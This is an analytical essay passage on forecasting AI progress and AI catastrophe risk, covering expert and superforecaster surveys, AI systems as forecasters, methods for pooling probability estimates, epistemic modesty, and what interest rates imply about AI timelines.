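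In the spring of 2026 the panel answered again a question from the previous summer about how much AI will matter by 2040. Answers were on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups in nine months.

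The superforecasters had even become slightly more bullish on some questions. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are mostly different people from those in the 2022 tournament, so the comparison is loose, but nine months of news about AI seem to have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together, which four months of argument in the tournament did not do.

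The panel still underestimated the pace of progress. One question concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

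### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

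Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

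He offers two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between. This is a small-scale version of the reference class problem, since he had to choose which period of the same trend to use. He had also misjudged how much progress a change in score represented. He now thinks a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but he had been treating it more like a step from 10 to 12.

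Not all forecasters expected slow progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey publicised by an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
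| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts' forecasts were nearly right for FrontierMath and too high for software repairs. The enthusiasts badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so their extreme-sounding belief made little difference to the accuracy of their forecasts for the year.

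Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore a little too strong for 2025. His list also isn't a random sample of forecasts, and a few powerful models can make many of them wrong at once. But the pattern predates his list. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that people in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

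Forecasters have done better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none so far, which counts as a success for the rule of expecting no change.

### AI as a forecaster

AI systems are now among the best forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The median superforecaster in the panel's February survey expected AI to beat that human mark by 2028, according to a summary quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Superforecasters probably underestimated how quickly AI would improve, even at forecasting.

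Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a system may only be copying human traders. The institute admits that its human baseline is ageing, and it planned a new round for the autumn.

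Metaculus provides a more current comparison because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

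Much of AI forecasters' skill comes from the outside view. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds such systems, reverses his opinion of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He says people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do, while an AI can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates and does in half an hour what would take him a week. In a survey of bot makers in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), 40 per cent of the 15 best performers said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 per cent of those in the bottom half.

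Yet these systems make the same mistake about AI that people do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly because techniques that work in every other field seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Using past cases more diligently evidently does not correct the error when the past is a poor guide.

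In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models gave a median 6 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, and the panel's experts gave 2 per cent. The models learned from the same human writing about AI risk that the experts have read, so their forecasts are hardly independent of the experts' forecasts.

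### Fast progress and catastrophe

People who expected rapid progress have been closer to right than people who doubted it. Their forecasts of catastrophe could still be wrong, because a catastrophe also requires the later premises in a chain like Carlsmith's to be true. The panel tried to separate the risk of catastrophe from the pace of progress by considering two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimate, for each scenario, of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last column shows their forecasts without assuming either scenario.

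| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Evidence of rapid progress should therefore raise the experts' estimate for 2100, but to about 10 per cent at most. A correct forecast of results on FrontierMath gives little support to the view that catastrophe is nearly certain once AI is powerful enough. Sceptics who relied mainly on AI being overhyped have lost that argument, but rapid progress is much weaker evidence against those who expected powerful AI to be controllable.

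Forecasts of smaller disasters will provide a better test than the 2022 forecasts of extinction. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. No one could score the extinction forecasts if humanity died out, and its survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent over the experts' 3 per cent by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

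### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to make such estimates. The first is to count similar past cases, but they see none for AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they think turns speculation into a number that looks more solid than it is.

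The tournament gives them some support. Its two groups of careful people ended up with estimates of the risk of extinction by AI that differed by a factor of eight, and their accuracy on other questions did not show which group to believe. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimated risk of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute guessed that the wording affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

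Forecasts also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The forecasting panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. The two estimates are compatible because the MIT study counts much smaller harms as catastrophic, a difference the headline figures don't show.

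Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament paper who was then working at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful even for rare or unique events. She says they let others track who forecasts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Her point about track records is sound for revenue, benchmarks and accidents, but weaker for extinction, where the tournament found no link between a good record and any particular view. Narayanan co-wrote the expert panel's founding paper, so he evidently doesn't object to precise forecasts about what AI can do and how people will use it.

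A government that refuses to estimate the probability must still decide whether to act. If it leaves AI companies alone because the risk is unknown, it is acting as though the risk were small. It can instead check whether a measure would be worthwhile across the range of plausible estimates. With 8 billion people alive, the experts' 0.3 per cent by 2030 comes to at least 2.4 million expected deaths. If that estimate is 100 times too high, the figure is 24,000. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would save 240,000 lives on average in the first case and 2,400 in the second. A cheap rule, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, could be worth having either way. Whether a long halt to AI development is worthwhile could depend on which figure is right, since a halt would also delay any medicines AI might discover.

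## Combining arguments, base rates and other people's opinions

People who have to act on the risk from AI can draw on base rates, arguments and other people's estimates, which usually disagree. The best-known advice on combining them comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. Like Kahneman, he starts from a base rate and adjusts it. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner ask how likely the Renzettis, a family with a five-year-old son and a small house, are to own a pet. The base rate for American households was 62 per cent. If pet owners are 1.5 times as likely as other households to have a young child (an invented figure), the estimate rises to 71 per cent.

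The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of, and 62 per cent is a better starting point than whatever a description of the family suggests. But the procedure needs a base rate, and people can't agree on one for AI.

### Using several outside views

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, suggested in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) that people use several reference classes instead of looking for the one correct class. He would give more weight to the more relevant and reliable ones and adjust the result only at the end. In his example, he is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, and online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food all favor a certain Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. None of his outside views included this effect, so he has a good reason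 to overrule them.

He also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that they have chosen one of many.

Muehlhauser thought an inside view could predict better than extending a long trend when people understand the causes well. He cited the speed of single computer processors, which rose for decades and then stalled in about 2004, for reasons that engineers had described. A researcher who later checked the industry's forecasts for him found that they had identified the obstacles early and predicted their timing well, but found nobody who had predicted that the obstacles would stop progress. The industry's projected speeds, which it called targets, stayed far too high until 2007.

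### Limiting the weight of one argument

Holden Karnofsky's method is meant for choosing what to do and need not produce a probability. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle space. A sequence thinker puts everything into one calculation. She might halve the vaccine charity's estimated benefit twice to allow for errors, and cut the space charity's by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn. These cuts divide the space charity's estimate by 8,000, but it is still higher if the original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's.

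A cluster thinker looks at the choice from several perspectives and limits the weight of each according to how likely its conclusion is to survive further investigation. The calculation counts as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour the vaccine charity, so the cluster thinker chooses it. If a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another, Karnofsky gives it no more weight than if the figure were ten.

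One of Karnofsky's reasons is that a single wrong number can ruin a long calculation. Another is that people sometimes know their judgement is poor. For example, a drunk man should not jump off a roof, however much good he calculates it would do. Karnofsky also values expert opinion because it often predicts "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point".

The drawback is that the limit also applies to good arguments. Karnofsky says he first dismissed several ideas, including some people's views on global catastrophic risks, as naive chains of logic, and later found that they had more research behind them than he had realised. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and lets others see where they disagree. He prefers to investigate with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking.

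The result of combining perspectives depends on how people divide them up, as with an average of reference classes. Conventional wisdom is counted three times if expert opinion, common sense and the record of similar projects all reflect it.

### Pooling three estimates

Suppose three people put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4, 3 and 30 per cent. The first two figures are close to the medians for superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, and the third is invented to represent someone much more worried. The simplest way to combine them is the arithmetic mean:

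(0.4 + 3 + 30) / 3 = 11.1 per cent

Another way is to convert them to odds, multiply the odds together and take the cube root. This is the geometric mean of the odds:

(0.4/99.6 × 3/97 × 30/70)^(1/3) = 0.0376, or 3.6 per cent

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the three people is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean suits people who are all interpreting the same evidence and whose errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten.

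Both rules are vulnerable to an extreme opinion. Nearly all of the arithmetic mean of 11.1 per cent comes from the most worried person. If the least worried person changed their estimate from 0.4 per cent to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 3.6 to 0.02 per cent. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose all three people see evidence that multiplies the odds of the danger by ten. Under the geometric rule, the answer is 27 per cent whether they update before or after pooling. Under the arithmetic rule, updating the pooled figure gives 56 per cent, while updating each estimate and averaging again gives 36. The second calculation omits a step. The most worried person expected such evidence more than the others did, so that person's estimate should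 now get more weight. Reweighting the estimates in this way gives 56 per cent again.

A third possibility is that each person knows something the others don't. If they all started from the same prior, one can work out the likelihood ratio behind each estimate and multiply the ratios together.

| What one assumes about the three people | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is right | 11.1% |
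| They read the same evidence with different errors | 3.6% |
| They have independent evidence and started from 1% | 34% |
| They have independent evidence and started from 10% | 0.4% |

The last two rows differ so much because a person who says 3 per cent has found evidence of danger if they started from 1 per cent, but evidence of safety if they started from 10 per cent. Tetlock's team used a milder version of this idea. They might raise an average forecast of 70 per cent to about 85 per cent, because people who each hold part of the evidence would be more confident if they shared it.

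The choice of rule can decide whether a policy is adopted, even when nobody changes their opinion. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government thinks it worth the cost if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point. If the combined estimate of the risk is 11.1 per cent, the law lowers it by 1.1 points and should pass. If the estimate is 3.6 per cent, the law lowers the risk by less than 0.4 points and should not pass.

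The government should therefore ask why the three people disagree. If one thinks that companies will be able to control advanced AI and another thinks that they won't, at least one of them is wrong, which favours the arithmetic mean. If they broadly agree about how events would unfold but assign different probabilities, the geometric mean is better. Real disagreements usually involve some of both, so an official who reports only one pooled figure hides the choice of mean, which may have determined the conclusion.

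### Whose opinion should count

Pooling assumes that other people's opinions deserve weight. The philosopher David Christensen gave a simple case in which they do. Two friends split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally accurate in the past (philosophers call such people epistemic peers), both should become much less confident in their answers.

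*In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, applied this reasoning to nearly everything. Lewis argued that people should usually give hardly any weight to the view they find most persuasive, and instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. On his account, an onlooker who learns that two equally reliable people disagree has no reason to side with either, and being one of those two people doesn't provide a reason.

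Yudkowsky took the other side that year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He agreed that an amateur should not expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. But he argued that many institutions offer no such reward. He had thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and people asked how he could know better than its professional economists. He answered that its officials gained nothing personally from getting policy right, and outsiders could not correct a mistake by trading. The bank later changed course, and he took the growth that followed as support for his view. He also treated his wife's winter depression successfully with far more light than doctors normally recommend, after finding no study that had tried it.

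These examples show that an amateur can sometimes be right when an institution is wrong. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them himself and did not compare them with a full list of his disagreements with experts. In the Japanese case, he also relied on economists who had criticised the bank. Lewis could accept that, since modesty requires following the most reliable people, who may not be the ones in charge.

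Their dispute is therefore largely about how to recognise reliable people. The two friends can check how accurate each of them was on earlier bills, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views of the long-run risks. Credentials aren't enough to identify reliable people either, because a machine-learning engineer who knows how to train a model may never have thought about how governments would react to it.

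People who judge others' reliability by their views on related questions may count only those who agree with them as peers, so deferring to peers doesn't change their minds. The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out this problem in 2007, using the example of two people who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many connected moral questions, so each has already concluded that the other is unreliable on the subject. In the same way, someone who fears AI may dismiss anyone who doubts that machines can have goals, and a sceptic may dismiss anyone who takes science fiction seriously.

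Modesty is still useful because it requires people who exclude a group's opinions to give a reason that doesn't assume the answer. They could point out that the group expected AI to be much worse at mathematics by now, although this is a limited reason because it concerns the pace of progress more than the danger. Excluding the group because it doesn't take the risk seriously would assume that the risk is serious.

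### The interest-rate test

Financial markets seem to avoid this problem, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to infer what investors expected from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as farming or industry did. They relied on a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so lenders need a higher rate to lend. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 per cent raises the interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

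A fuller version of the model allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, and assumes a 15 per cent chance that it causes extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The model gives a rate of 2.8 per cent if there is no chance of transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away, or investors were making an enormous mistake from which others could profit. They considered this the best available outside view of AI timelines, but thought people should use it alongside several other models.

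The test can't distinguish hopes about AI from fears about it. If the date of AI's arrival is held fixed, raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100 per cent moves the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. A low rate is therefore evidence against AI arriving soon, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI would be safe.

Some critics doubt that people who fear extinction would save less. Some evidence suggests they would, at least when the danger is personal. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a bond trader's opinion of AI is very different from a medical diagnosis, so these findings may not carry over. Also, a trader who expects catastrophe profits only if other investors come to agree before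 it happens.

Other critics question whether faster growth must raise interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI may create much better things to buy, in which case a dollar would bring more satisfaction later and people would save more now. Caleb Maresca built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, the gains from AI go mainly to owners of risky assets, while people who rely on safe bonds may expect to be poorer and therefore save.

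Real rates have since risen a good deal, and the American 30-year rate passed 3 per cent in August 2026, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a Chinese market report. Taken literally, the model implies that a rise of about 1.4 points since 2022 means investors now see a chance of more than 20 per cent by 2043. But there are other explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links high real rates to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, and most of the rest to inflation and deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) notes that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell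 sharply in early November, and takes this as evidence that deficits are responsible.

Studies of how interest rates moved around the dates of AI news fit the theory less well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner, when the formula implies that yields should have risen. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) also finds that AI news lowered estimates of the long-run real rate, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, even though those estimates rose by about a full point over the same years.

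In the simplest model, the falls in yields would mean that each release made investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large. They also consider that AI may enrich people who save a lot, or make government debt safer, but they can't tell which explanation is right. Investors seem to react to AI, but if good news about AI can push yields either way, the level of yields has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's forecast.

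### Overlapping evidence

All these procedures go wrong if people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a base rate gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 per cent, an expert says 10 per cent, and a reader finds an argument for the danger that seems to deserve a likelihood ratio of 5. Moving from 1 to 10 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of 11, so the reader multiplies the odds by both 11 and 5 and gets a probability of 36 per cent. But if the expert says 10 per cent because of that same argument, the reader has counted it twice, and the probability should be 10 per cent.

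Sceptics can make the same mistake with base rates. If the expert reached her 10 per cent by adjusting upwards from the 1 per cent base rate, a reader who pools the two figures "to be cautious" counts the base rate twice, lowering the estimate to about 3 per cent by the geometric rule.

Deference causes a less visible kind of overlap. Suppose three forecasters' own impressions of a risk are 10, 2 and 2 per cent, which average 4.7. The first publishes her 10 per cent. The second averages it with his own 2 and publishes 6. The third averages her own 2 with both published figures and also publishes 6. A reader who averages the three published figures gets 7.3 per cent, more than one and a half times the average of the forecasters' own impressions. The published figures also make the forecasters appear to agree far more than they do.

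Lewis suggests a good way to avoid counting the same opinions twice. People should keep two estimates, one based on their own view of the evidence and one that also takes everyone else's opinions into account. They should act on the second but tell others the first, because the second already includes other people's opinions.

A reader can ask the expert which base rate she started from and whether she has considered the argument, to find out how much of it her 10 per cent already includes. If she has never heard of the argument, 36 per cent may be about right. If she knows it well and still says 10, the reader's enthusiasm for it is little reason to go higher. If nobody can ask her, the reader can treat 10 and 36 per cent as the ends of a range.
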